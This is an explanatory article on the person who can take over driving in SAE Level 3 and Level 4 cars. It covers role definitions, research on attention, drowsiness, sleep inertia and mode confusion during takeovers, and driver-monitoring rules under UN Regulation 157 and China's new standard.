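# Auxiliary drivers in SAE Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles: the person on board who can take over driving

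## Who the auxiliary driver is and what Levels 3 and 4 ask of that person

An auxiliary driver is a person in an automated vehicle who is not driving while the automation is on but can take part in driving. This is usually someone in the driver's seat of a car that drives itself along a motorway to the exit, where the person has to steer again. Until then, the person may read, look out of the window, or receive information from the car about what it is doing. Most research on the role concerns the takeover, the moment when driving passes from the machine to the person.

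How important the takeover is depends on the vehicle's design, which engineers usually describe with a six-level scale. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued the scale as J3016 in January 2014. SAE largely adopted a scheme that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published in 2013 and added a top level. The definitions below come from the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

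### The driving task and who performs it

The scale divides up what SAE calls the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, horn and signals so that others notice the vehicle. The task doesn't include deciding where to go or when to leave, so a person who only enters a destination is not driving in SAE's sense.

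An automated driving system is hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. SAE uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5. The word "sustained" excludes emergency braking and electronic stability control, which intervene briefly while the driver continues to drive.

Every such system below Level 5 has an operating domain (SAE's "operational design domain"), the conditions its manufacturer designed it for. A domain can include limits on road type, speed, weather, time of day and traffic. One of SAE's examples is a system that works only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The edges of a domain are not always sharp. If lane markings disappear for a short stretch, a system may continue by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead, and only a longer gap counts as leaving the domain.

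Fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave its operating domain. Either a person drives, or the vehicle comes to a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. SAE treats fallback as a separate ability from driving, and Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the system can perform it without a person. A system can drive competently for an hour inside its domain and still have no reliable way to handle a failure of its own radar.

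| Level | Steering, braking, accelerating | Watching and responding to the road | Fallback | Operating domain | Person in the driver's seat while the automation is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Person and system (the system either steers or controls speed) | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
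| 2, partial driving automation | System | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Person | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

An SAE level describes the driving function in use at a given moment, not the car. The same car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam system and Level 4 parking, so its owner's role can change several times while they sit in the same seat.

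The manufacturer assigns a level to state what the design is meant to do, and SAE holds that no complete set of tests could establish the level from outside. The design also determines the person's role, so someone who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the fallback-ready user in SAE's terms, but is failing at the role. Experiments are needed to show whether people can do what the design requires of them.

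SAE International last revised J3016 on 30 April 2021, and that edition is still current. The technically equivalent ISO text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is still in its first edition. ISO/SAE began work on a successor in August 2023, so the wording of the roles may change.

### The definition by Omeiza and colleagues

SAE does not use the term "auxiliary driver", which comes from research on explanations. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey of that field by researchers at Oxford and Nottingham, defines the term and lists the people who might need an explanation of an automated vehicle's behaviour. The survey defines an explanation as a piece of information, in text, speech or pictures, that gives an intelligible reason or part of a reason for an outcome or event. It sorts people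 by who they are and what they want the explanation for, because an engineer tracing a fault and a parent in the back seat need very different amounts of detail.

Class A covers end-users and the wider public: passengers, auxiliary drivers, pedestrians (with a separate entry for those with reduced mobility) and other road users such as cyclists. Class B covers the developers who build the automation and the technicians who maintain the vehicles. Class C covers regulators, system auditors, accident investigators and insurers.

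Within Class A the auxiliary driver stands next to the passenger. Both ride in the vehicle and both may use its explanations. The passenger has no responsibility for any driving, whereas the auxiliary driver is "a special in-vehicle passenger" who "can also participate in the driving operations". Omeiza and colleagues add that such people may exist mainly in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. (They count five SAE levels; there are six, because the numbering starts at 0.)

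Classing the auxiliary driver as a lay user affects what the car should tell this person. According to the survey, lay users may be satisfied with a friendly explanation that requires little background knowledge, while developers would want technical terms and fine detail. Omeiza and colleagues also argue that passengers and auxiliary drivers should be able to ask for an explanation as soon as the vehicle does something undesired. But the auxiliary driver fits awkwardly in this class, because no other member could respond to an explanation by taking the wheel. Misunderstanding why the car is braking would puzzle or alarm a passenger, but it may lead an auxiliary driver to steer the wrong way.

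The definition leaves one thing open. "Can participate" might mean that the person is free to drive, or that the vehicle depends on it.

### A duty at Level 3, an option at Level 4

SAE International closes that gap by splitting the role in two. It recognises five kinds of human user: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, the dispatcher who sends out a driverless vehicle, and the remote assistant who advises one from a distance. A person has only one of these roles at a time but can move through several during a trip. Someone in the driver's seat can be a driver, a fallback-ready user or a passenger. A passenger has no role in operating the vehicle.

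In SAE's strict terms, then, a passenger who can take part in driving is a contradiction. The survey's wording is defensible because it uses "passenger" in the everyday sense and groups people by the explanations they need, which may well be similar for Level 3 and Level 4 users. But the two levels differ in what happens if the person does nothing, so the grouping doesn't suit that question.

At Level 3 the person is the fallback-ready user, and the design relies on them. SAE requires that they be qualified and able to drive, and that they be receptive to the car's takeover request (SAE's "request to intervene") and to any obvious failure of the vehicle. Being receptive requires less than being watchful, so the person need not supervise the system or keep an eye on the road. SAE compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring the alarm beforehand. The person should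 notice and act if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, even if no request comes. They are not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror, because the loss does not affect the system's driving.

When the system issues a request to take over, the person must do so promptly and decide whether to drive on or stop the car. The system must issue the request early enough for the person to respond appropriately and keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards, though SAE gives no exact figure. Some Level 3 systems can stop the car themselves when, for example, there is a clear hard shoulder alongside. They are still Level 3 because they cannot do this in every case that requires it, and in the remaining cases the person is responsible for safety.

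At Level 4 the person in the same seat is a passenger, who need not respond to anything and may be asleep. A Level 4 car can still sound an alert as the end of the motorway approaches, and the passenger may be unable to tell it from a Level 3 request. SAE does not class this alert as a "request to intervene". It means that somebody will have to drive if the trip is to continue. If nobody does, the system carries out the fallback and stops the car safely. Readers evidently found this boundary hard to follow in earlier editions, since SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists clearer language on the difference between Levels 3 and 4 first among that year's changes.

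The person's power to take over also differs between the levels. A Level 3 system must give up the driving task as soon as the fallback-ready user wants it, because that person may have felt something the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 passenger, unlike the fallback-ready user, has no duty to take over, and the system may make them wait if they want to drive. In a tight curve, it can hand over gradually as the person's steering shows that they are fully engaged. In a fast convoy with small gaps between the vehicles, it can leave the convoy first, since a human driver might not cope at that distance. A manufacturer may even rule out takeovers altogether to reduce the risk of a crash.

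"Auxiliary driver" covers the person on board at both Level 3 and Level 4, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. If an experiment finds that people absorbed in a film respond late, that is a safety problem at Level 3, because the car may have no dependable way of stopping by itself. At Level 4, the car stops on the hard shoulder and the occupant is delayed. How well people drive after taking over matters at both levels, since a passenger who chooses to drive can do it as badly as one who has to.

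Safety drivers in Level 4 test vehicles have a duty to intervene, but that duty comes from their employer and does not change the vehicle's SAE level. Legislators have their own names for the person in the seat, and SAE's roles are technical and do not determine liability.

### One motorway trip

The roles are easier to tell apart in an example journey. A commuter lives in a village, works in a city and owns a car with a Level 3 traffic-jam system for motorways.

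The commuter is the driver from the house to the slip road. Traffic on the motorway is flowing freely, which is outside the system's operating domain, so the system cannot be switched on and the commuter keeps driving. Ten kilometres later the traffic thickens, and the commuter switches the system on and becomes the fallback-ready user, free to look away from the road but not to sleep. When the lane markings fade for a few hundred metres, the system keeps driving without alerting the commuter.

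Then police start directing all traffic off at the next exit because of a serious crash ahead. This is one of SAE's examples of a situation that a traffic-jam system cannot handle. The car issues a takeover request and keeps driving for several seconds. The commuter looks up, works out what is happening, takes the wheel and, as the driver again, follows the officers' signals down the ramp. Without the crash, the car would still have issued a request when the jam cleared.

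With a Level 4 system built for motorway speeds, the same commuter still drives as far as the motorway. Once the system is on, the commuter becomes a passenger and may doze. If a component fails on the way, the system moves the car out of the traffic lanes and stops it. Shortly before the city exit, an alert sounds, and the commuter wakes up, takes the wheel and drives the rest of the way to the office. If the commuter sleeps through the alert, the system stops the car safely.

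On an ordinary morning, the two trips would look the same to an observer in the back seat. Both times the commuter drove, stopped driving, heard a signal and drove again. The trips differ in what would have happened if the commuter had not taken over, which depends on the car's design. The commuter has to know this in advance because an ordinary trip would not teach it.

### Who sits in this seat in late 2026

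Private cars with Level 3 systems have become harder to buy in Europe and the United States. Honda was the first to sell one, a Legend saloon with a traffic-jam system, in Japan in 2021. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first to sell Level 3 in Europe and that both have since moved their effort to Level 2 systems.

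Later reports describe three carmakers pulling back from Level 3. Padeanu (2026) reported on 23 November, in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, that BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is continuing development. Mercedes has dropped Level 3 from its new cars in the United States because the system proved too limited for real conditions, according to *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* on the Ukrainian motoring site Auto24. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes both withdrawals as temporary. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its system was ready for use, but shelved it before selling it because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand, according to 凤凰网.

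The same article cites an analysis in which the automotive data firm Mobility Global blames a narrow operating domain, high cost and infrequent use. The narrow domain makes use infrequent, because a system that works only in motorway jams frees its owner from watching the road for only a small part of most trips. The manufacturer still has to pay for backup hardware, testing against rare situations, and the legal risk of being responsible while the system drives.

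Mercedes now promotes MB.Drive Assist Pro, which King (2026) reviews as a "Level 2++" system in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*. SAE recognises no such level and warns that qualified and fractional levels blur the division of roles that the scale is meant to clarify. A person using a "Level 2++" system is still a Level 2 driver, who has to watch the road throughout. An owner who moves to such a car from a Level 3 model gets automation on many more roads but is no longer an auxiliary driver.

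Robotaxis are becoming more common, according to Autohaus, but their growth adds few auxiliary drivers because a customer in the back of a robotaxi has no means of driving it.

Volkswagen has shown its Level 3 system in China on two models that it does not intend for the West (Carscoops, 2026, *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*). In October its Chinese arm had a permit to test Level 3 in Hefei and was aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). The permit covers only testing, so customers are not yet driving these cars.

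In the United States, General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system. The term implies at least Level 3, since a Level 2 driver has to keep watching. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that the system will come first to an updated Cadillac Escalade IQ for the 2028 model year. Full-size petrol SUVs and light pickups are to follow, and then crossovers, but the company has given no dates for these later vehicles.

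## What happens to a person's attention while the car drives

When a commuter switches on the traffic-jam system and picks up a phone, they first stop watching the road. Their situation awareness, a current and correct understanding of the traffic around the car, then goes out of date. For example, a van that was behind them may now be alongside. Because the car is driving, they also take their hands and feet off the controls and stop feeling how it responds. On a long, dull drive, they become less alert and may fall asleep.

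Level 3 permits all of this except sleep, so the fallback-ready user may know very little about the traffic when a takeover request comes.

Researchers mostly use a definition of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a person may see brake lights, realise that a queue has formed, and expect the driver behind to pull out. A glance at the road may be enough for perception, but understanding and projection build on it and take longer.

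### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists call a person in this state "out of the loop". The phrase probably comes from control engineering, where a controller senses a system, acts on it and senses the result. Driving researchers used it loosely for years, some to mean anyone whose hands were off the wheel and others to mean people who had stopped paying attention.

*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) proposed a common definition of being out of the loop on behalf of a working group of academics and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan. The definition separates the physical part of driving (steering, braking and accelerating) from the cognitive part (monitoring the driving situation). Monitoring requires the person to understand how the situation will develop as well as watch it.

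A person who both controls the car and monitors the driving is in the loop. Someone who monitors while the car steers and brakes is on the loop, as a Level 2 driver should be. Anyone who is not monitoring is out of the loop, including a driver who is steering an ordinary car while lost in thought. Merat and colleagues treat the three states as parts of a continuum. For example, a system that steers but lets the driver feel its steering forces through the wheel keeps that driver partly in the loop.

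Physical control matters because drivers learn about the road and the car partly through their hands, feet and seat. Studies of pilots in the 1970s and 1980s found that when automation was flying the aircraft, pilots were slower to detect a change in how it handled, and recovered less well, than pilots who flew by hand.

Drivers' mental engagement with driving also weakens quickly. As the level of automation rises, their gaze generally becomes more scattered, and they look less at the centre of the road and more at other tasks. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, an experiment that measured electrical responses in the brain, found reduced attention at Level 2 too early for long-term boredom to explain it.

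People seem to be poor judges of this loss. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes an experiment in which people drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. With it on, they rated their situation awareness higher but recognised hazards more slowly. Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* also felt more aware with Autopilot on, because they had more time to look around. They were Level 2 drivers who had to watch real roads, so their impressions can't be generalised to a Level 3 user watching a film. But a carmaker would be unwise to rely on either group's own sense of readiness.

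At Level 3 the person is out of the loop by design, neither driving nor monitoring. Merat and colleagues doubt that this will always work in practice, and suggest that the person may have to keep monitoring to stay receptive to a takeover request. They also leave open whether people can safely go straight from out of the loop to driving, without first spending time on the loop, where they monitor but don't drive. If people can't, a Level 3 system must either give them time to monitor before they take the wheel or require them to monitor throughout, which would make it a Level 2 system.

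### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry is older than automated cars. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Its starting point is a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator must then do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and step in when the automation fails.

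Automation also makes taking over harder, because manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. When bringing a process to a new level, an operator who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct, instead of getting there smoothly with a few actions. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so an operator whose skill may have faded needs more of it than usual.

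An operator who has to intervene suddenly in an automated plant also lacks knowledge of the current situation, and so can act only on minimal information. By contrast, Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Her last point was that an automatic alarm with a sound has to do the monitoring, because vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. She then asked who would notice if the alarm failed.

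The objection to monitoring mostly does not apply to Level 3, because the takeover request is the kind of audible alarm that Bainbridge recommended. Her question about who would notice if the alarm failed still applies. A person reading a book will notice a burst tyre without an alarm, but will not notice that the system has misread the road and should have issued a request.

Level 3 users lose track of the situation just as the plant operators did. A motorway is easier to understand than a chemical plant, and the user can see most of what matters through the windscreen and mirrors. But a Level 3 user has only seconds to catch up before taking over, whereas the plant operators gave themselves at least fifteen minutes.

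The more conditions a system can drive in, the less its owner drives by hand and the greater the risk of losing skill. The owner of a system that works only in motorway jams still drives most of each trip and stays in practice. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a review from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, cites work from 2024 suggesting that people who rarely drive by hand lose some of the automatic skill that makes driving easy. It recommends regular manual driving and repeated practice of takeovers in safe conditions. Studies have linked such takeover practice to faster and steadier responses.

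Reliable systems give drivers little practice at taking over. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the most operator training, because its operators so rarely have to intervene. Private motorists get no such training. Most of the evidence on practice comes from experiments with a short series of takeovers, whereas an owner may meet one difficult request after months of easy ones. Hua and colleagues found that little was known about how safely Level 3 systems perform in real traffic.

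Bainbridge's solution was that the machine should stop a process automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. Level 4 fallback follows the same reasoning.

### Reading, playing and listening

Non-driving tasks differ in what they occupy. A film takes the eyes and ears, a tablet takes the hands as well, and a difficult phone call leaves the eyes and hands free but occupies the mind. A task can also make a person miss a takeover request that relies on the same sense. A person wearing headphones can miss a chime, and one bent over a book can miss a symbol on the dashboard.

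Hua and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues compared listening to novels, watching TikTok videos and playing games. Games imposed the highest mental load and listening the lowest. Listeners had much better situation awareness during the takeover than people who had been watching or playing. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to mental load, but listening also leaves people free to look at the road, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the lower load.

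In a 2021 study by Shi and Frey, every participant did at least two non-driving tasks during Level 3 driving. Common choices included using a phone, reading, texting, eating and watching films.

These findings seem to support banning the more absorbing tasks. Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023) would restrict tasks under certain conditions, such as complex traffic or doubts about the automation's reliability. But a person without a task still needs something to do for an hour, and an experiment from the same year suggests that watching the road is less safe than it appears.

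McKerral, Pammer and Gauld (2023), in *Supervising the self-driving car*, had people take a long, tiring simulated drive with one critical takeover near the start and another near the end. Some had to monitor the car passively throughout, while others could do tasks they chose. By the end, the monitoring group showed less situation awareness than the group with tasks. The difference was mainly in schemas, the stored expectations people use to make sense of what they see. In the group with tasks, scores near the end did not differ significantly from those near the start.

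This result does not show that a game is harmless, because the comparison group was likely to do poorly. Its job was to keep watching, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for long. Zhu and colleagues compared one task with another, whereas McKerral and colleagues compared self-chosen tasks with enforced watching, so both results can be right. Together, the two experiments support a light task that the person can drop easily, at least on a long drive, but not a rule that the person must sit and watch. McKerral and colleagues still conclude that awareness declines over time in either case, so a task may slow the loss without preventing it.

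### Drowsiness after half an hour

Drowsiness is one reason people do poorly at passive watching. *Tiredness and level 3*, from the German insurers' accident research body UDV, describes a 2016 experiment on drowsiness that the insurers funded at the Technical University of Braunschweig. Sixty people aged 18 to 87 drove in a simulator, in four groups of 15. Two groups had slept about five hours the night before and came in the evening. The other two had slept nearly eight hours and came during the day. Within each pair, one group drove manually and the other had Level 3 automation.

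The participants had no phone or other task. Trained observers watched each person's face on camera. Every five minutes, they counted signs such as yawns and slow eyelid closures and converted the counts into a score from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired).

*Asleep at the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2019) reported that people using automation showed signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and after about 40 minutes. Several people in the automated groups closed their eyes for long periods. The 15-to-35-minute range is close to Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although her figure came from people watching for signals and these participants were allowed not to watch.

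When the takeover request came, the tired users quickly got into position to drive but took longer to understand the situation. According to UDV, 90 percent had looked at the road within about a second and had their hands and feet in place within three to four seconds. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 percent to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, up to six seconds longer than for drivers who had been in control all along. Apart from the first look at the road, the tired users' times were similar to those of alert people in an earlier UDV study who had been heavily distracted by an engaging task. Half an hour of boredom may therefore delay a takeover about as much as deep absorption in a task.

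Vogelpohl and colleagues conclude that people cannot stay alert through long automated drives without something to do. They suggest monitoring drivers for fatigue, or giving them distractions that the car can control. The experiment made it hard to stay awake, because participants could not talk, read or use a phone, and a simulator lacks the danger that helps keep people awake on a real road. A commuter with a phone would probably stay awake longer but be less aware of the traffic.

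### Waking up at the wheel

Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle wakes up with sleep inertia, a groggy state between sleep and full wakefulness that can last up to 30 minutes.

Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, tested 31 people in a simulator, once when they were alert and once after waking them from sleep confirmed by brain recordings. Fifteen seconds after waking, they made more errors in taking over than when alert. Their lane keeping was very poor for the first three minutes, then recovered quickly. They also drove more slowly after sleep, and their speed was less steady for at least ten minutes. For a Level 4 commuter who sleeps until the takeover warning before the city exit, the worst three minutes could fall on the ramp and at the first junctions. More warning helps, and *Resync* (2021) cites a related experiment in which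 60 seconds appeared to be enough for a takeover after sleep.

Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, gave 24 people the chance to sleep for 20, 40 or 60 minutes in a simulated car whose seat reclined automatically. The length of the nap had only a minor influence on how they drove afterwards, so a shorter nap is not a dependable way to prevent poor driving after waking. The stage of sleep just before the request to take over mattered more. People made more driving errors after waking from N2 or N3, the two deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep, than when they had already been awake. After waking from N1, the lightest stage, they mainly took longer to respond.

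The recordings also showed that after people woke from deeper sleep, the slow brain waves typical of sleep persisted while their heart rate rose. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the higher heart rate reflects the stress of having to act while half asleep. If so, a car that measured only heart rate might misclassify a groggy person as alert. The researchers advise against waking people from deeper sleep to drive, and recommend giving anyone woken this way time to recover before taking over.

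The participants had averaged about four hours of sleep the night before, so they probably slept more deeply in the car than a rested commuter would. But they were asked to take over on a straight, empty road, which made the takeover easy.

### Mode confusion

A person who is wide awake can still be wrong about whether they or the car is driving. This is called mode confusion, and it happens when people misunderstand which automation is active and therefore which tasks are theirs. Aviation researchers studied it in airline cockpits long before cars had comparable systems. It is a particular risk in cars that offer several levels of automation on the same trip.

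In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), researchers at Delft University of Technology and Örebro University, studied what drivers expect to happen when they touch the controls while the automation is on. They analysed an online survey of 838 licensed drivers, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents were given descriptions of Level 2 and Level 3 automation and asked who would mainly control steering, speed and distance after the driver braked, turned the wheel or pressed the accelerator. The table gives the percentage who said the driver would.

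| What the person does | Level | Steering | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 2 | 76.9 | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| Presses the brake | 3 | 51.9 | 74.1 | 82.8 |
| Turns the wheel | 2 | 93.9 | 47.1 | 46.1 |
| Turns the wheel | 3 | 85.4 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Presses the accelerator | 2 | 44.4 | 73.0 | 86.4 |
| Presses the accelerator | 3 | 40.8 | 67.3 | 82.3 |

Most respondents expected to take over whichever control they had just used, but they disagreed about whether they or the car would operate the others. For example, about half thought that the driver would be steering after braking at Level 3, and half thought that the car would. On average, under 3 percent of answers were "I don't know".

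Respondents consistently expected the car to keep doing more of the driving at Level 3 than at Level 2, and this affected whether they would hold the wheel. At Level 2, more than 99 percent would hold it after any intervention, but at Level 3 about 34 percent would not hold it after braking and 40 percent would not after accelerating. If the system switched off completely when one of these people touched the brake, nobody would be steering.

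The effect of turning the wheel varies by manufacturer. Kim and colleagues checked the owner's manuals of nine brands with Level 2 systems and found that turning the wheel switched off the steering function in five of them. In all nine, the car kept controlling speed and distance, although nearly half the respondents expected it to stop. A driver who changes brands may have to unlearn a habit that was correct in the old car.

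Respondents disagreed much less about the takeover request. Fewer than 10 percent thought the car would still be performing any of the tasks afterwards, and about 95 percent would have their hands on the wheel. But they differed on how to take over. Given several options, 73 percent chose putting their hands on the wheel, 55 percent pressing the brake, 46 percent turning the wheel and 34 percent pressing a button. In the Braunschweig simulator, the automation stayed on until the person braked or used a stalk, and in Tomzig and colleagues' simulator, participants had to press a button on the steering wheel. A person who thought gripping the wheel was enough would have left the automation on in either simulator without realizing it.

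The survey measured expectations about imagined situations, and many respondents had never used even a Level 2 system. Owners would learn some of the rules from their own cars, but mostly those for actions they take often. Kim and colleagues propose switching off all the automated functions after a takeover request, so that nobody has to work out which ones are still on. At Level 3, the functions would have to stay on until the person had taken control.

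## How the car checks that the person can take over

A Level 3 system relies on a person who may be absorbed in a film or close to sleep, so the car has to keep checking that they could respond to a takeover request. Sensors in the cabin record the person's position and movements, and software calculates measures such as how long their eyes have been shut. The system then applies rules to these measures to classify the person as available or unavailable. If they are unavailable, the car warns them, then issues a takeover request, and finally stops by itself if nobody responds.

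### From sensor to verdict

The simplest sensors detect whether someone is sitting in the seat and, through a switch in the buckle, whether the belt is fastened. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals detect hands, steering force and pedal movements, but they provide little information during Level 3 driving, because a person using the system as intended may not touch the controls for half an hour.

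Most of the information comes from a camera pointed at the person's face, usually with infrared lighting so that it works in the dark. In each frame, the software locates the face and points on it, such as the eyelids and the corners of the mouth. It uses the arrangement of these points to estimate head pose, the direction in which the face is pointing. Adding the position of the pupils gives the direction of gaze, which is more precise but harder to measure through sunglasses. The gap between the eyelids shows how far the eyes are open.

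One frame with closed eyes may only be a blink, so the software has to add up eye closure over time. A common measure of drowsiness, PERCLOS, is the share of a period in which the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. Longer periods give steadier figures but slower detection. If the period is a minute and the alarm threshold is 20 percent, a wide-awake person who suddenly falls asleep will have their eyes shut for 12 seconds before the alarm goes off.

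### The availability criteria in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. Section 6 requires the car to check that the person is in the driving position, has their seat belt fastened, and is available to take over.

For the third check, the car must treat the person as unavailable unless at least two separate criteria have each shown them to be available in the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples include using a control that only the driver can reach, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. The manufacturer chooses the combination and must justify it with documented evidence to the technical service, the body that tests the car for the approval authority.

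If sunglasses hide the person's eyes and the car can monitor only one criterion, it must respond as if the person were unavailable, even if they are wide awake. The car may also classify the person as unavailable before the 30 seconds are up.

The car's response depends on which check fails. If the person unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a takeover request. If the person is in place but seems unavailable, the car first gives a distinctive warning until the person reacts appropriately. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. The system can't be switched on unless the person passes all three checks.

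Under these limits, if someone blinks and shifts in the seat, which satisfies two criteria, and then falls asleep at once, the car may count them as available for another 30 seconds and then sound the warning for 15. After the takeover request, it normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins an automatic stop. That adds up to 55 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers about two kilometres. The system is still driving all this time, so the delay is dangerous only if the car comes to something it can't handle while the person it depends on is asleep.

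### Present, awake and ready

The seat and belt checks establish that a person is present, and the availability criteria give some evidence that the person is awake. Neither shows that the person is ready, meaning able to understand the traffic and drive safely within the time the car allows. For example, someone absorbed in a video game still blinks and moves, so they easily meet the availability criteria.

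This fits the role of the fallback-ready user, who does not have to watch the road. The car can reasonably require more of the user only after it requests a takeover.

The regulation's second test is whether the person is attentive. When the person takes hold of the wheel in response to a takeover request, the system switches off only if the car confirms that they are attentive. The car counts them as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head mainly towards the driving task. The rule suits what drivers expect, since putting the hands on the wheel was the most popular way of taking over in the survey by Kim and colleagues. It also prevents the system from handing over to somebody who has gripped the wheel while still looking at a phone.

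But the test is easy to pass. The tired users in the Braunschweig experiment looked at the road and got into position within a few seconds, so most could probably have passed by then, although they needed much longer to check the mirror and the speedometer. A camera can track where a person's eyes are pointing, but it can't directly measure whether they have understood what they are looking at.

### Monitoring in the Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW systems

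Hua and colleagues compared the three Level 3 systems on sale in 2025. All three had a camera facing the driver, but the published descriptions differ on what the camera monitored.

| System | Position of the camera | What the car monitored | Stated condition for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Far side of the central screen | Direction of the face, eye openness, body movement | Present |
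| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Upper part of the instrument panel | Head and both eyes | Awake and visible |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Upper part of the instrument cluster | Eye opening, head position, shape of the face, seating position, belt, hands on the wheel, steering force, pedals | Facing forward |

BMW lists the most sensors, and Hua and colleagues describe its monitoring as strong. BMW may use the extra sensors partly because it was the first carmaker to gain approval for a Level 2 and a Level 3 system in the same car. The monitoring in that car has to apply two standards to the same driver, who may read a message at Level 3 but not at Level 2.

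Hua and colleagues compared the systems using public descriptions, so their comparison doesn't show which was best at detecting an unavailable person. A short entry may only mean that the company published less. They note that nobody has thoroughly evaluated how usable and effective these systems are. A fair test would count how many sleeping or slumped people each car missed and how often it warned people who were fine.

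### China's mandatory standard

China will require such monitoring by law from 1 July 2027, when the standard GB 44721-2026 takes effect. Issued on 30 July 2026, it is the country's first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

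*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author compiled with the help of language models, summarises the ministry's account of the contents. A system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and a Level 3 system must monitor whether the user is able to take over. The summary mentions no such duty for Level 4, where the vehicle must reach safety without the occupant's help. Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety file, and outside laboratories will run confirmation tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

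The summary gives no number of criteria or time window, so it can't show whether China's rule is stricter than the UN's. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* reports that the draft refers to UN Regulation 157, but that could mean anything from copying the two-criteria rule to borrowing some definitions. The technology news site TechNode reports that the final text is public. China's market regulator and its standardisation administration, which issued the standard, keep the official record on their national standards platform, and a manufacturer would have to work from the Chinese text there.

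### Predicting how a takeover will go

The car judges whether the person is "available" based on the last half-minute. Some researchers have tried to predict how the person will take over, so that a car could give a slow or distracted person more time.

*DeepTake* (2021), by Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, is a well-known early attempt to predict takeovers. They trained a neural network on data from people who took over from a simulated automated car after doing other tasks. Its inputs were vehicle data, bodily signals such as eye movements and heart rate, and questionnaire answers. It predicted whether the person would take over with 96 percent accuracy, how quickly with 93 percent, and how well with 83 percent. The quality of the takeover was the hardest to predict, although it matters most for safety. Heart rate can also be an unreliable input, since Tomzig and colleagues found it raised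 in people who were still groggy from deeper sleep.

A monitor that is highly accurate in a simulator may still not be accurate enough for a car that makes the same judgement all day. For example, if one person in a hundred is unready and a monitor judges both ready and unready people correctly 96 percent of the time, then in 10,000 checks it would catch 96 of the 100 unready people. It would also raise false alarms for 396 of the 9,900 ready people. About four in five alarms would therefore be false, and the proportion would be higher if unready people were rarer.

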